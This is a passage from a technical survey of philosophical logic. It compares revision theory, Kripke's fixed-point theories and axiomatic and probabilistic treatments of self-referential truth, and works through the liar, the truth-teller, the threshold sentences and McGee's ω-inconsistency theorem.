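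The table follows the liar and the threshold sentence with index 1/2. The agent starts with λ outside the extension of "true" and with p₀(π) = 0. Each frequency includes the stage above it and becomes the agent's probability at the next stage.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | true | false | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| Frequency of λ | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 3/6 | 4/7 | 4/8 |
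| π | true | false | false | true | false | true | false | true |
| Frequency of π | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 | 3/6 | 3/7 | 4/8 |

The liar alternates between true and false whatever its probability is, so its frequency tends to 1/2. The threshold sentence π is true at a stage exactly when its probability, the frequency with which it has been true so far, is below 1/2. At stage 0 the probability is 0, so π is true and the frequency rises to 1. π is then false at stage 1, which lowers the frequency to 1/2, and false again at stage 2, because 1/2 is not below 1/2, which lowers it to 1/3. Thereafter, whenever the frequency is exactly 1/2 after n stages, π is false at the next stage, which lowers the frequency to (n/2)/(n + 1), and true at the one after, which restores it to 1/2. The lower value is 1/(2(n + 1)) below 1/2, and this gap shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the frequency of π also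 tends to 1/2.

The same feedback works for any index r between 0 and 1. The sentence is true when its frequency is below r and false when it is above r. Stage n can shift the frequency by at most 1/(n + 1), so the frequency tends to r, the value that the reflection principle requires.

Leitgeb wanted the resulting probabilities to satisfy what he calls Probabilistic Convention T:

p(φ) = p(T⌜φ⌝), for every sentence φ.

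An agent can't accept every T-biconditional, but it can give both sides of each one the same probability. The liar λ must then get probability 1/2, because λ is equivalent to ¬T⌜λ⌝, so p(λ) = 1 − p(T⌜λ⌝) = 1 − p(λ). The frequencies with which φ and "φ is true" hold across revision stages also agree in the long run, because "φ is true" has the value at each stage that φ had at the stage before. After n stages, the number of times each has held differs by at most one, so the frequencies differ by at most 1/n.

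The frequency with which a sentence is true across revision stages doesn't always converge. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) constructs a sentence whose truth value switches only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each run is twice as long as everything before it, so the frequency keeps rising to at least 2/3 and falling to at most 1/3. Leitgeb's solution was to use a Banach limit, a generalised limit that gives every bounded sequence a value and doesn't change when the sequence shifts by one place. The choice among Banach limits is arbitrary for a sentence like this one.

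### A limit rule for numbers

The finite stages are also not enough. If the agent starts with an empty extension, the earlier sentence U about the series of truth claims is false at every finite stage, so its frequency is always 0. Campbell-Moore's thesis therefore extends the sequence through the ordinals. The agent restarts its count after each limit stage, so the probability it gives a sentence at stage ω+5 is the fraction of the five stages from ω to ω+4 at which that sentence is true.

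At limit stages, Gupta and Belnap's rule carries over whatever has stopped changing. This works for verdicts, which have only two values, but a frequency can keep approaching a number without reaching it. For example, if the agent starts with nothing in the extension of "true", the sentence "'0 = 0' is true" is false at stage 0 and true at every later stage. Its probability therefore runs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. Because the probability never settles, the usual rule would allow the agent to give the sentence probability 0.17 at stage ω.

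We could fix the example by requiring the agent to adopt the limit of the probabilities whenever there is one, but other problems would remain. Some sentences have probabilities that stay close to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 without converging, and the rule wouldn't keep them there. It also wouldn't prevent the agent from giving 0.6 to both such a sentence and its negation, even though their probabilities add up to 1 at every earlier stage after the first.

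Campbell-Moore's own rule is that if a closed property of the agent's whole hypothesis about truth and probability is nearly stable before a limit stage, it must hold at that stage. A property is closed if, whenever every hypothesis in a convergent sequence has it, the hypothesis the sequence converges to has it too. For example, "φ has probability at most 1/2" is closed, but "φ has probability below 1/2" is not, because values below 1/2 can converge to 1/2.

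The restriction to closed properties is necessary. In the example with "'0 = 0' is true", the probability is eventually above 0.9 and below 1, above 0.99 and below 1, and so on for every such range. No real number lies in all of these ranges. If we include the endpoints, only 1 does, so the rule sets the probability to 1. In general, any finite number of the closed properties hold together at some earlier stage, so by compactness some hypothesis has all of them.

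Near stability matters at later limits. Just after each limit stage, the liar's frequency is 0 or 1, and it then settles around 1/2 again. The claim that the frequency is within 0.01 of 1/2 is therefore never stable across many limits, but it is nearly stable, so the liar has probability 1/2 at stage ω×ω. The threshold sentence behaves similarly. Its probability is exactly 1/2 at stage ω, so it is false at that stage. At the following stages its probability is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and so on, returning towards 1/2.

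The limit stages have several good features that Campbell-Moore didn't build in separately. The extension of "true" is complete and consistent, the probabilities obey the classical laws for finite combinations, and Probabilistic Convention T holds exactly. But the rule has costs too:

- The list D₀, D₁, D₂ that made T# ω-inconsistent has the same effect on every limit stage here, for certainty as well as for truth.
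- The rule never determines a unique hypothesis. Infinitely many remain at each limit stage, and the existence proof uses the axiom of choice.
- Every sentence has probability 0 or 1 immediately after a limit stage, since the agent has only one stage to count.

### Sampling the whole sequence

Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb instead take one long revision sequence for truth and consider finite samples of its stages, which needn't be consecutive. A sentence's frequency in a sample is the proportion of the sampled stages at which it is true. They combine the samples using an ultrafilter, which in effect specifies which collections of samples count as "enough". For any collection, either it or its complement is enough, and if two collections are enough, so is their overlap. A sentence φ has probability r if, for any margin, however small, φ's frequency is within that margin of r in enough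 samples. This gives every sentence a probability, even one whose frequency never converges.

The liar's probability depends on the ultrafilter. One that favoured samples of even-numbered stages could make it 0 or 1. Campbell-Moore and colleagues prevent this by requiring that samples made up of unbroken runs of stages be enough to determine the probabilities, however long the runs have to be. The liar then gets 1/2, a sentence whose truth value repeats the pattern true, true, false gets 2/3, and Probabilistic Convention T holds.

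They also offer a version with infinitesimal values, which depends on a choice of ultrafilter. If the agent starts with an empty extension, "'0 = 0' is not true" is true at stage 0 and never again. It is a philosophical question whether its probability should be infinitesimal, because it was true once, or exactly 0, because stage 0 was a bad guess. The first answer treats all stages equally and the second ignores early ones, so no ultrafilter can give both. The compromise they find most attractive applies to limit rules such as Herzberger's, under which the whole sequence eventually repeats. They discard the stages before the defective hypotheses disappear, stop at the first repetition, and give the stages in between equal weight.

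These frequencies are not degrees of belief. A sentence such as "The coin lands heads" has the same truth value at every stage, because revision never changes the ground model, so its frequency is 0 or 1 after the start. Campbell-Moore and colleagues describe their values as semantic probabilities, which replace truth values for paradoxical sentences. They suggest that an agent's degrees of belief should be weighted averages of the semantic probabilities it considers possible. An agent that knows the liar's semantic probability is 1/2 should then believe the liar to degree 1/2. This gives the agent a reason for that value, but only if it already accepts that its beliefs should match frequencies along a revision sequence.

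### Axioms for an agent's own probability

A different approach is to write down laws for self-referential probability and see which can hold together. Axiomatic theories of truth fall into two families, because no consistent theory with arithmetic can have both of these principles:

- Factivity: if φ is true, then φ.
- Necessitation: from a proof of φ, infer that φ is true.

Theories like Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's keep Necessitation, while theories like the one Solomon Feferman based on Kripke's construction keep Factivity. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (2024), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb argue that the choice is easier for probability. An agent can reasonably give probability 1 to something false, so Factivity has little appeal when "true" is replaced by "has probability 1". Necessitation resembles the standard axiom that necessary truths have probability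 1, so they follow Friedman and Sheard in keeping it.

Their basic system, RKf, adds these laws to a theory of the rational numbers:

- every probability is a single number from 0 to 1;
- p(not φ) = 1 − p(φ);
- p(φ or ψ) = p(φ) + p(ψ) − p(φ and ψ), and a disjunction is at least as probable as each disjunct;
- a purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it holds;
- if the system proves φ, then p(φ) = 1.

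RKf has a model with the ordinary natural numbers and proves no new mathematics. To build the model from revision, we extend the set of sentences that become stable over the finite stages to a complete consistent set. We then give probability 1 to its members and 0 to all other sentences. Because this model uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, RKf alone doesn't require an intermediate probability for the liar or for π.

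Adding self-knowledge to RKf is difficult. Cieśliński and colleagues rule out the principle that an agent certain of φ is certain that it is certain of φ. They also rule out the principle that if an agent is certain that p(φ) < 1, then p(φ) < 1. The second principle fails because of the earlier sentence γ, which is equivalent to "p(γ) < 1". If γ were false, p(γ) would be 1, so the agent would be certain of γ and therefore certain that p(γ) < 1. By the second principle, p(γ) would then be below 1, which contradicts the assumption that γ is false. This proves γ, so by Necessitation p(γ) = 1, which contradicts γ.

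They also refute a principle that Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial: an agent's probability for φ, given that its probability for φ is a, should be a. When φ is γ and a = 1, the condition "p(γ) = 1" is equivalent to "not γ", and no agent can be certain of γ given that γ is false. The agent must therefore give the condition, and so "not γ", probability 0, which means that p(γ) = 1. Since we have proved this, Necessitation makes the agent certain that p(γ) = 1, which contradicts its giving that claim probability 0. RKf does remain consistent if we add the principle that an agent certain that it is certain of φ is certain of φ.

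Their stronger system, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition. It is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which Cieśliński and colleagues consider almost as bad as inconsistency, so they recommend RKf as the background for debates about rational belief. They leave open what a good Kripke-Feferman-like theory of subjective probability would be. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper contains a plausible candidate. Her axioms combine Feferman's theory of truth with laws for interval-valued probability, and they are complete for her semantics if we add a rule that infers "Every number is F" from all its instances. Her system proves "λ or not λ" but assigns it lower probability 0, so Necessitation fails. The system does have models with the ordinary natural numbers that satisfy her interval version of the Gaifman condition. But it needs a truth predicate as well as a probability predicate, and its agent assigns no single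 probability to the liar, so it isn't a theory of the classical subjective probability that Cieśliński and colleagues set out to axiomatise.

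## Which self-judgements settle under each theory?

The theories agree about ordinary sentences and disagree about most self-referential ones. Comparing them requires translation because they don't share a vocabulary. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle has a word for its own probability but none for truth, so we translate "is true" as "has probability above 1/2 for me". The theories of truth have no word for probability, so we give probability 1 to the sentences an agent calls true and 0 to all others. The threshold sentence π with index 1/2 then becomes "This sentence is not true", which is the liar.

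A dagger in the table marks cells that depend on a translation. For T* and T#, "true" means the theory accepts the sentence, "false" means it accepts the negation, and "unsettled" means it accepts neither.

| Sentence | Strong Kleene least fixed point | Maximally consistent supervaluation, least fixed point | T* | T# | Reflective probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | true | true | true | true | 1 |
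| "2 + 2 = 4" is true | true | true | true | true | 1† |
| Liar, λ | undefined | undefined | unsettled | unsettled | 1/2† |
| Truth-teller, τ | undefined | undefined | unsettled | unsettled | 0, 1/2 or 1† |
| Loop: A, B, C | all undefined | true, true, false | true, true, false | true, true, false | 1, 1, 0 or 1/2, 1/2, 1/2† |
| λ or not λ | undefined | true | true | true | 1† |
| Every sentence is true or not true | undefined | true | true | true | 1† |
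| π with index 1/2 | undefined† | undefined† | unsettled† | unsettled† | 1/2 |

The reflective agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 because its background theory includes arithmetic. Its evidence would determine the probability it assigns to "Snow is white."

The liar's probability depends on how we translate "true". If we choose "has probability 1 for me", the liar becomes "I am not certain of this sentence", which has probability 1 instead of 1/2. "λ or not λ" and "Every sentence is true or not true" get probability 1 on any translation, because they remain logical truths. Probabilistic versions of Kripke's construction and revision theory can handle π without a translation. The first assigns it the interval from 0 to 1 under the strong Kleene rules, and the second gives it a long-run frequency of 1/2.

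The theories also differ on which sentences are paradoxical. Under the strong Kleene rules, "λ or not λ" is paradoxical by Kripke's definition, but supervaluation and revision both make it true. *Comparing Fixed-Point and Revision Theories of Truth from the Perspective of Paradoxicality* (Lin, 2020) examines this difference across ten fixed-point theories and three revision theories.

### Why revision decides the loop

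We would naturally reason about the loop by cases. If A is true, then B is true, because B says that A is true. If A isn't true, then C is true. Either way, one of B and C is true, which is what A says, so A is true.

Revision follows this reasoning because it covers both cases. Each of the eight possible hypotheses counts a different set of the three sentences as true. If the agent revises all eight at once, only {B}, {C}, {A, B} and {A, C} remain after one revision, {A, B} and {A, C} after two, and {A, B} after three.

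At the strong Kleene least fixed point, the agent doesn't reason by cases. All three sentences start undefined, and the value of "B is true or C is true" depends only on the values of its two halves, so all three stay undefined even though exactly one of B and C must hold. Maximally consistent supervaluation uses this fact, so A becomes true at the first stage, and B becomes true and C false at the second.

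The least fixed point leaves the loop undecided because the agent starts with no verdicts and has to build up every one. The strong Kleene rules alone don't force this outcome, since some of their fixed points make A and B true and C false. None gives the three sentences any other truth values. If A were false, C would be true, and that would make A true. Kripke's largest intrinsic fixed point therefore agrees with revision theory about the loop.

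A reflective agent has two options for the loop:

- If p(A) is above 1/2, the agent is certain of B and certain that C is false. It is then certain that its probability for B is above 1/2, so it is certain of A. The values are 1, 1 and 0.
- If p(A) is below 1/2, the agent is certain of C, and therefore of A, which contradicts the assumption.
- If p(A) is exactly 1/2, neither B nor C can have a probability above 1/2, or the agent would be certain of A. Their probabilities add up to 1, so both are 1/2. The agent can't tell whether either of them is a tiny bit above 1/2, so it can remain unsure about A.

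A lower threshold rules out the last option. Suppose that "true" means "has probability above 0.4 for me" and that p(A) = 0.4. Either B or C must have a probability of at least 1/2, so the agent would be certain of A, which contradicts the assumption. On this translation the only possible values are 1, 1 and 0, which match the verdicts of revision theory.

### The truth-teller and the starting point

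The truth-teller is stable in every revision sequence, but its value depends on the starting hypothesis. The liar never stabilises in any sequence, so T* and T# leave both sentences unsettled.

A self-supporting sentence need not depend on the starting hypothesis. The earlier sentence μ says that either μ or its negation is true. After one revision the hypothesis contains exactly one of the two, so μ is in the extension of "true" from stage 2 onwards. Its presence there keeps it true, so T* accepts it. The truth-teller remains unsettled because revision preserves whichever value it starts with.

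Philosophers disagree about whether a theory should single out one answer. Kremer (2009), in *Comparing Fixed-Point and Revision Theories of Truth*, imagines two communities that differ only in how they use "true". One follows the least fixed point and the other follows a different fixed point, perhaps one that makes the truth-teller true. In both communities, a sentence and the claim that it is true always have the same status. Someone who insists on the least fixed point must still say that the second community doesn't mean truth by "true".

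Michael Kremer argued in 1988 that favouring one fixed point goes against the idea behind Kripke's theory, which is that the concept of truth consists only of the rule that calling a sentence true goes with asserting it. Kremer and Rivello report that Kripke endorsed this reading in correspondence. On this reading, an agent could call the truth-teller true without misusing the word, but its verdict would be informative only about its own usage.

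The reflective agent's truth-teller is "My probability for this sentence is above 1/2". The reflection principle permits three values:

- If the agent's probability is above 1/2, it is certain of this, so the probability is 1.
- If the probability is below 1/2, the agent is certain that the sentence is false, so the probability is 0.
- If the probability is exactly 1/2, the agent knows only that it lies in intervals that extend to both sides of 1/2. It can therefore give probability 1/2 to being slightly above.

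Adapting the earlier proof from Kakutani's theorem shows that each value belongs to some reflective probability. We first consider only the coherent probabilities that give the sentence probability 1. An agent that takes such a p to describe its own beliefs is certain that it gives the sentence a probability above 1/2, so every member of f(p) also gives the sentence probability 1. Since f(p) therefore stays within this set, the theorem provides a fixed point there. The same argument works for 0. If p gives the sentence probability 1/2, some members of f(p) give it 1 and others give it 0, so f(p) also contains an average that gives it 1/2.

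A small change is enough to move the agent away from the middle value, 1/2. Applying f takes it from 0.51 to 1 and from 0.49 to 0. Exact introspection would rule out 1/2 altogether, as it did for the threshold sentence.

*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to analyse such truth-tellers with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem implies that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. Coherence and reflection alone don't similarly require the probabilistic truth-teller to have probability 1, since they also permit probability 0.

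### Whatever is grounded is categorically true

Revision theory gives every grounded sentence the same verdict as the least fixed point. To prove this, we run Kripke's construction from the empty interpretation alongside an arbitrary revision sequence, and show that at every stage α, the hypothesis h_α includes everything in the extension E_α and nothing in the anti-extension A_α.

1. At stage 0, Kripke's agent has no verdicts, so any hypothesis agrees with them.
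2. Suppose that h_α agrees with the verdicts at stage α. It is then one way of filling in the gaps that Kripke's agent has left. If the Kleene rules make a sentence true despite the gaps, it remains true however we fill them, so it is in h_{α+1}. Likewise, a sentence that the rules make false is not in h_{α+1}.
3. At a limit stage, each of Kripke's verdicts comes from some earlier stage, and he never withdraws a verdict. The revision sequence has therefore agreed with it at every stage since then, and the limit rule carries it over.

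Once Kripke's construction reaches its least fixed point, every later hypothesis in the revision sequence agrees with all its verdicts. This holds for any revision sequence, so every sentence that is true or false at the least fixed point is categorically true or false, respectively. The converse fails because revision settles the loop and "λ or not λ", while the least fixed point gives them no truth value.

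Kremer proves the result for supervaluation over all completions, whose verdicts include all those of strong Kleene. The proof doesn't extend to the maximally consistent scheme, because a hypothesis at a limit stage may be incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the negation law for λ is true at that scheme's least fixed point, but T* doesn't accept it.

T# accepts that law, but Kremer has another example that T# can't settle either. It uses an infinite list of sentences and a sentence β:

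- K₀ says that "β is true" and "β is not true" are both true.
- K₁ says that K₀ is true, K₂ says that K₁ is true, and so on.
- β says that some sentence in this list is true and that β is not true.

Under maximally consistent supervaluation, K₀ is immediately false because no consistent completion contains both of the sentences it mentions. The rest of the list then becomes false one sentence at a time, followed by β.

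In a revision sequence, the agent may count both "β is true" and "β is not true" as true at stage 0. K₀ then enters the extension at stage 1, K₁ at stage 2, and so on, and each sentence drops out as the next one enters. At every finite stage after stage 0, some sentence in the list is therefore in the extension. β then depends only on its claim that it is not true, so it alternates like the liar. The agent can repeat this choice at the next limit stage. Of the three revision theories, only Tᶜ, which excludes inconsistent hypotheses, accepts everything that is true at the maximally consistent least fixed point.

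Campbell-Moore (2018), in *Dealing with self-reference*, announced a closer connection between revision and the supervaluational version of Kripke's theory. One such connection appears when we revise a whole set of hypotheses at once, as her construction with sets of probabilities does. Supervaluation also uses many classical extensions for "true", but after each stage the agent keeps only the verdicts that all the extensions share and readmits every extension compatible with those verdicts.

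In the loop, four hypotheses remain after the first revision. Each contains exactly one of B and C, but they differ on each of A, B and C. An agent that admits all completions therefore goes back to all eight possibilities and makes no progress. Revision keeps the four hypotheses and goes on to settle the loop.

The two methods match for the liar. Revision turns a hypothesis that contains λ into one that doesn't, and vice versa, so a set containing both kinds can stay the same even though each member changes. The supervaluational verdict is "undefined" because the members disagree. The match isn't exact for a full language with ordinary arithmetic. There, the earlier list D₀, D₁, D₂, … prevents any non-empty set of hypotheses from being stable, just as it did for sets of probabilities.

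In *Revision without revision sequences*, Rivello uses "revision-theoretic supervaluation" to bring the ideas of revision theory into Kripke's fixed-point framework. He intends each stage to improve on the ones before.

### A strong "not" and a word for stability

Gupta and Belnap object that three-valued theories work only for languages that lack certain words. One such word is a strong "not", written ~, where ~P is true if P is false or undefined, and false if P is true. Let δ be the sentence "~(δ is true)". If δ is true at a fixed point, then it is false, and if it is false or undefined, then it is true. No fixed point can therefore make δ true, false or undefined, so Kripke's construction fails for a language with this "not".

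Jan Łukasiewicz's biconditional causes similar trouble, because it is true when both sides are undefined. Let λ be the liar, which is undefined at every fixed point. A sentence ε that denies "ε is true if and only if λ is true" then has no consistent value. If ε is undefined, the biconditional is true, which makes ε false. If ε is true or false, only one side of the biconditional is undefined, so the biconditional and ε are both undefined.

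The language used to state a theory of truth may well be richer than the one the theory describes. Kremer explains that Gupta and Belnap's complaint is instead about the language we set out to understand. English seems to have a strong "not", and the liar sentence we can form with it is unstable whatever we suppose about it. Kripke's theory covers only a liar with a weak "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in Gupta and Belnap's view, this liar "ceases to be intuitively paradoxical".

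Defenders of Kripke can reply that "undefined" is the absence of a truth value, so we can't define a connective by saying what it does to undefined sentences. But people seem to understand the remark "The liar isn't true, because it fails to make a statement". Kripke accepted that such remarks belong to a metalanguage, so an agent using his theory can't make them.

Revision theory allows the strong "not", because every sentence is true or false at every stage, so the two kinds of negation coincide. But it has a similar difficulty with "stably true". Suppose the ground model includes a predicate meant to apply to exactly the sentences that are stably true in every revision sequence, and let σ be "σ is not stably true". Revision doesn't change the ground model, so σ has the same truth value at every stage.

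- If σ is stably true, then what it says is false. It is therefore out of the extension of "true" from stage 1 onwards, so it isn't stably true.
- If σ isn't stably true, then what it says is so. It is therefore in the extension from stage 1 onwards in every sequence, so it is stably true.

Therefore, no ground model can contain a correct predicate for stable truth in the whole language. One response is to treat "stably true" as another circular concept. The agent guesses which sentences are stably true, uses that guess to work out the revision sequences, and then corrects it. The sentence σ then alternates as the liar does, but the agent needs a new word for what is stable in this larger process, and the same problem arises for that word.

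One could also accept the limitation and say that a theory of "true" doesn't have to cover "stably true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the charge that revision theory really has more than two values by distinguishing truth values from statuses. The theory presupposes only two truth values, but it gives sentences many statuses, such as "categorically true" and "unstable". "Stably true" is a technical term for one of these statuses, whereas "not" is an everyday word, so Kripke's theory has the more serious gap as an account of ordinary language. Both theories still limit an agent that wants to report which of its judgements have settled.

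### Truth without vicious reference

The dispute also covers Gupta and Belnap's claim that "true" behaves classically under revision theory when the language has no vicious reference. Under the strong Kleene least fixed point, "true" never behaves classically, because "Every sentence is true or not true" is always undefined. In 2010 Kremer examined whether revision theory has this advantage, judging each theory by its own standard of vicious reference.

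A ground model has no vicious reference, according to a theory, if the vocabulary other than "true" and quotation names singles out only sentences that the theory settles. For example, the predicate "is on the blackboard" meets this condition if the theory settles every sentence on the blackboard. "True" behaves classically in a ground model if the theory settles every sentence in the language there. A theory passes the test if "true" behaves classically in every ground model that has no vicious reference according to that theory.

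Kremer's 2009 paper proves that T* passes. Once any two revision sequences have settled all the sentences that the vocabulary singles out, their hypotheses may still disagree about other sentences, but each disagreement is reversed for the sentence's negation. Without quotation names, the language can't express the difference, so after one more revision the hypotheses agree about every sentence that contains no quotation. After another, they agree about sentences with one layer of quotation, such as "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. After ω revisions they agree about every sentence, and further revision changes nothing.

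T# fails because of the earlier list D₀, D₁, D₂, …, which begins with "Some sentence in this list is not true". If the language's only special vocabulary is a predicate for belonging to this list, T# accepts every sentence in the list, so there is no vicious reference under T#. A further sentence in this language is "At least two sentences in this list are not true".

After most limit stages, one gap moves down the list, and the further sentence is false. By stage ω×ω, however, each sentence in the list has dropped out and returned infinitely many times, so the free limit rule lets the agent leave out both D₀ and D₁. Two gaps then move down the list together, and the further sentence is true until after the next limit stage. If the agent does this at every multiple of ω×ω, the further sentence keeps switching between long runs of true and false, so it isn't even nearly stable and T# doesn't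 settle it.

This example doesn't count against T*, because T* doesn't settle the sentences in the list. By T*'s stricter standard, the language does contain vicious reference, so the test places no requirement on T*.

Several fixed-point theories also behave classically when there is no vicious reference. Kremer's results cover the maximally consistent least fixed point and the largest intrinsic fixed points, including the strong Kleene one. This behaviour is therefore a reason to prefer T* to T#, but not to prefer revision theories to fixed-point theories in general.

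Stefan Wintein took up the discussion in 2014, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. He proposed that if a theory implies that there is no vicious reference, it should instead let us assert every T-biconditional. He argued that this requirement is better than Kremer's and not equivalent to it. It is closer to what Tarski required of a definition of truth, since he wanted the definition to imply the T-biconditionals but didn't require it to settle every sentence.

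## Are settled self-judgements true?

A self-judgement settles when the agent reaches a fixed verdict on it or a definite probability for it. Whether a settled judgement is correct depends on how we interpret the self-predicate. We can interpret "true" according to the agent's theory, using the least fixed point or the hypotheses in a revision sequence. A settled judgement that holds on this interpretation is correct according to the theory. Or we can let "true" apply to exactly the sentences the agent accepts, and let P⌜φ⌝ denote the probability the agent actually gives φ. A settled judgement that holds on this interpretation correctly describes the agent.

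A settled self-judgement can be false, as with the sentence "Either the truth-teller or its negation is true". In every revision sequence, exactly one of the truth-teller τ and its negation ¬τ is in the extension of "true" from stage 1 onwards. The disjunction is therefore stably true in every sequence, so T* accepts it. But T* accepts neither τ nor ¬τ, so the disjunction is false for an agent that follows T* and takes "true" to mean "accepted by me".

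### Safe verdicts and missed truths

At the strong Kleene least fixed point, every verdict is correct about the agent. Let E be the extension of "true" there, and suppose that "true" applies to exactly the sentences in E. This fills every gap in Kripke's interpretation by counting the undecided sentences as not true. As we saw, the Kleene verdicts stay the same however the gaps are filled, so they all hold on this reading.

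But the agent misses many truths about itself. It doesn't accept the liar sentence λ, so "λ is not true" describes it correctly, yet it can't assert this. It can't assert "τ is not true" or "Every sentence is true or not true" either, though both are correct about it.

In the three-sentence loop, the right answers depend on the agent, because the sentences are about what that agent accepts. Kripke's agent accepts none of the three. C says that A is not true, so C describes this agent correctly, while A and B don't. An agent that follows T* accepts A and B and rejects C, and these verdicts are correct about that agent.

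Kripke's guarantee can fail under supervaluation. As we saw, an agent using the maximally consistent scheme accepts "For every sentence, it or its negation is true" but accepts neither λ nor ¬λ, so the general claim is false about the agent.

### Classical reasoning about Kripke's predicate

An agent might try to recover the missing truths by reasoning about its truth predicate in classical logic, for which it needs axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains that such theories add "true" to the language as a primitive word and lay down principles for it, instead of defining it in a richer language. Feferman's axioms, known as KF, restate Kripke's rules as principles of this sort. For example, "P and Q" is true if and only if P and Q are both true, and "S is not true" is true if and only if the negation of S is true. A further axiom, consistency,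 rules out a sentence and its negation both being true.

With these axioms the agent can prove the liar. Let λ be the sentence "λ is not true", with λ as its direct name.

1. Suppose that λ is true. Then "λ is not true" is true, since that is the same sentence.
2. By the axiom for "not true", the negation of λ is true.
3. By consistency, λ is not true, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So λ is not true. This is what λ says, so the agent has proved λ.

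The agent now asserts both the liar sentence λ and that λ is not true. It avoids a contradiction only because KF lacks the rule of Necessitation, which would let the agent infer "λ is true" from its proof of λ.

The conclusion correctly describes Kripke's fixed point, because λ is not in E. But the agent has just accepted λ, so the conclusion is wrong about what the agent accepts. The word "true" no longer covers everything the agent is prepared to assert.

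Replacing consistency with the opposite axiom, that every sentence or its negation is true, reverses the problem. If λ were not true, its negation would be true. That negation amounts to "λ is true", so λ would be true. The agent therefore proves that λ is true and has to deny λ itself.

*Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth* (Halbach and Horsten, 2006) compares KF with an axiomatisation that uses strong Kleene logic throughout. Step 4 fails in that logic, because a supposition that leads to a contradiction may be undefined rather than false. The agent avoids asserting the liar but loses much of KF's mathematical strength. The paper measures the strength of both systems against ramified analysis, which builds up sets of numbers in levels indexed by ordinals. The strong Kleene system is as strong as ramified analysis with levels below ω^ω, while KF is as strong as ramified analysis with levels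 below the far larger ordinal ε₀.

### Near stability and infinite lists

Revision theory has a different problem with the list in which D₀ says "Some sentence in this list is not true" and each later sentence says that the one before it is true. We saw that T# accepts every sentence in the list, so it accepts both the truth of each one and the claim that some sentence in the list is not true.

D₀ is right on almost every hypothesis, because some sentence is missing. But T# accepts the whole list, so D₀ is false about an agent that follows T#.

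T* can't fail in this way, because it accepts a generalisation whenever it accepts every instance. Suppose that "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on are all stably true in some revision sequence. Each instance has an ordinal after which it stays true. There are only countably many of these ordinals, so some ordinal θ comes after them all. From θ onwards, every instance holds. The ground model contains only the ordinary numbers, so "Every number is F" also holds from θ onwards and is therefore stably true.

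The argument fails for near stability because the Dₙ take different numbers of stages to return after a limit. Each one returns after finitely many stages and stays until the next limit, but the number of stages grows with n, so no finite wait is long enough for all of them. The problem does not arise for T*, which contains none of these sentences because each keeps dropping out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds another sentence to this example, which says that either it is true itself or at most one sentence in the list is not true. At stage ω, every sentence in the list is in the set of sentences counted as true, so the added sentence enters that set at ω+1. From then on it supports itself, and T* accepts it. Later in some sequences, two sentences in the list are missing from the set at once, so the claim about the list that first supported the added sentence fails. The added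 sentence stays in the set because it is already there, and it is still correct about the agent, which does accept it.

### McGee's theorem

The failure of T# is an instance of a general result that McGee (1985), in *How truthlike can a predicate be?*, proved about truth predicates. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, states it with these conditions on a theory in classical logic:

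- it contains a weak theory of arithmetic, Robinson's Q;
- if it proves φ, it proves that φ is true (Necessitation);
- it proves that if the negation of a sentence is true, the sentence is not;
- it proves that if "if φ then ψ" and φ are true, so is ψ;
- it proves that if "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on are all true, "Every number is F" is true.

Any such theory is ω-inconsistent. This means that, for some property F, it proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, but also proves that not every number has F. The theory may still be consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of these instances.

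McGee observed that arithmetic can describe repeated uses of "is true". Let Tω⌜φ⌝ mean that φ is true, that "φ is true" is true, and so on for every finite number of repetitions. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ equivalent to ¬Tω⌜γ⌝.

1. Suppose Tω⌜γ⌝. Then γ is true.
2. The theory proves that γ implies ¬Tω⌜γ⌝. By Necessitation this conditional is true, so its consequent, "¬Tω⌜γ⌝", is true as well.
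3. By the supposition, "γ is true", "'γ is true' is true" and so on are all true. The last condition in the list then makes the generalisation over them true, and that generalisation is "Tω⌜γ⌝".
4. A sentence and its negation would both be true, which the theory rules out. So it proves ¬Tω⌜γ⌝, and therefore γ.
5. From γ, Necessitation gives "γ is true", then "'γ is true' is true", and so on. The theory proves every instance of the generalisation that it has just refuted.

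The sentence γ says that at least one sentence in this series is not true: γ, "γ is true", "'γ is true' is true", and so on. D₀ says the same about its own list, so McGee's proof constructs that list inside arithmetic.

Stern connects the result with Löb's theorem, which says that if a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it proves φ. If we add the ω-rule, which lets the agent infer "Every number is F" once it has derived all the instances, then Tω meets the conditions that Löb's theorem places on provability. The theory also proves "if Tω⌜0 = 1⌝, then 0 = 1", because its truth predicate is consistent, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. Stern therefore describes McGee's theorem as a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and credits Hannes Leitgeb with making essentially the same point in 2001.

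To avoid ω-inconsistency, an agent has to give up at least one of McGee's conditions. KF lacks Necessitation, and T* lacks the law for negation. Tᶜ satisfies that law but does not satisfy the one for generalisations, because at stage ω its hypothesis can contain every sentence in the D list, including the one that says some member is not true. T# satisfies all of McGee's conditions, at least when its ground model is ordinary arithmetic, so by his theorem it is ω-inconsistent.

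### FS as a process that never finishes

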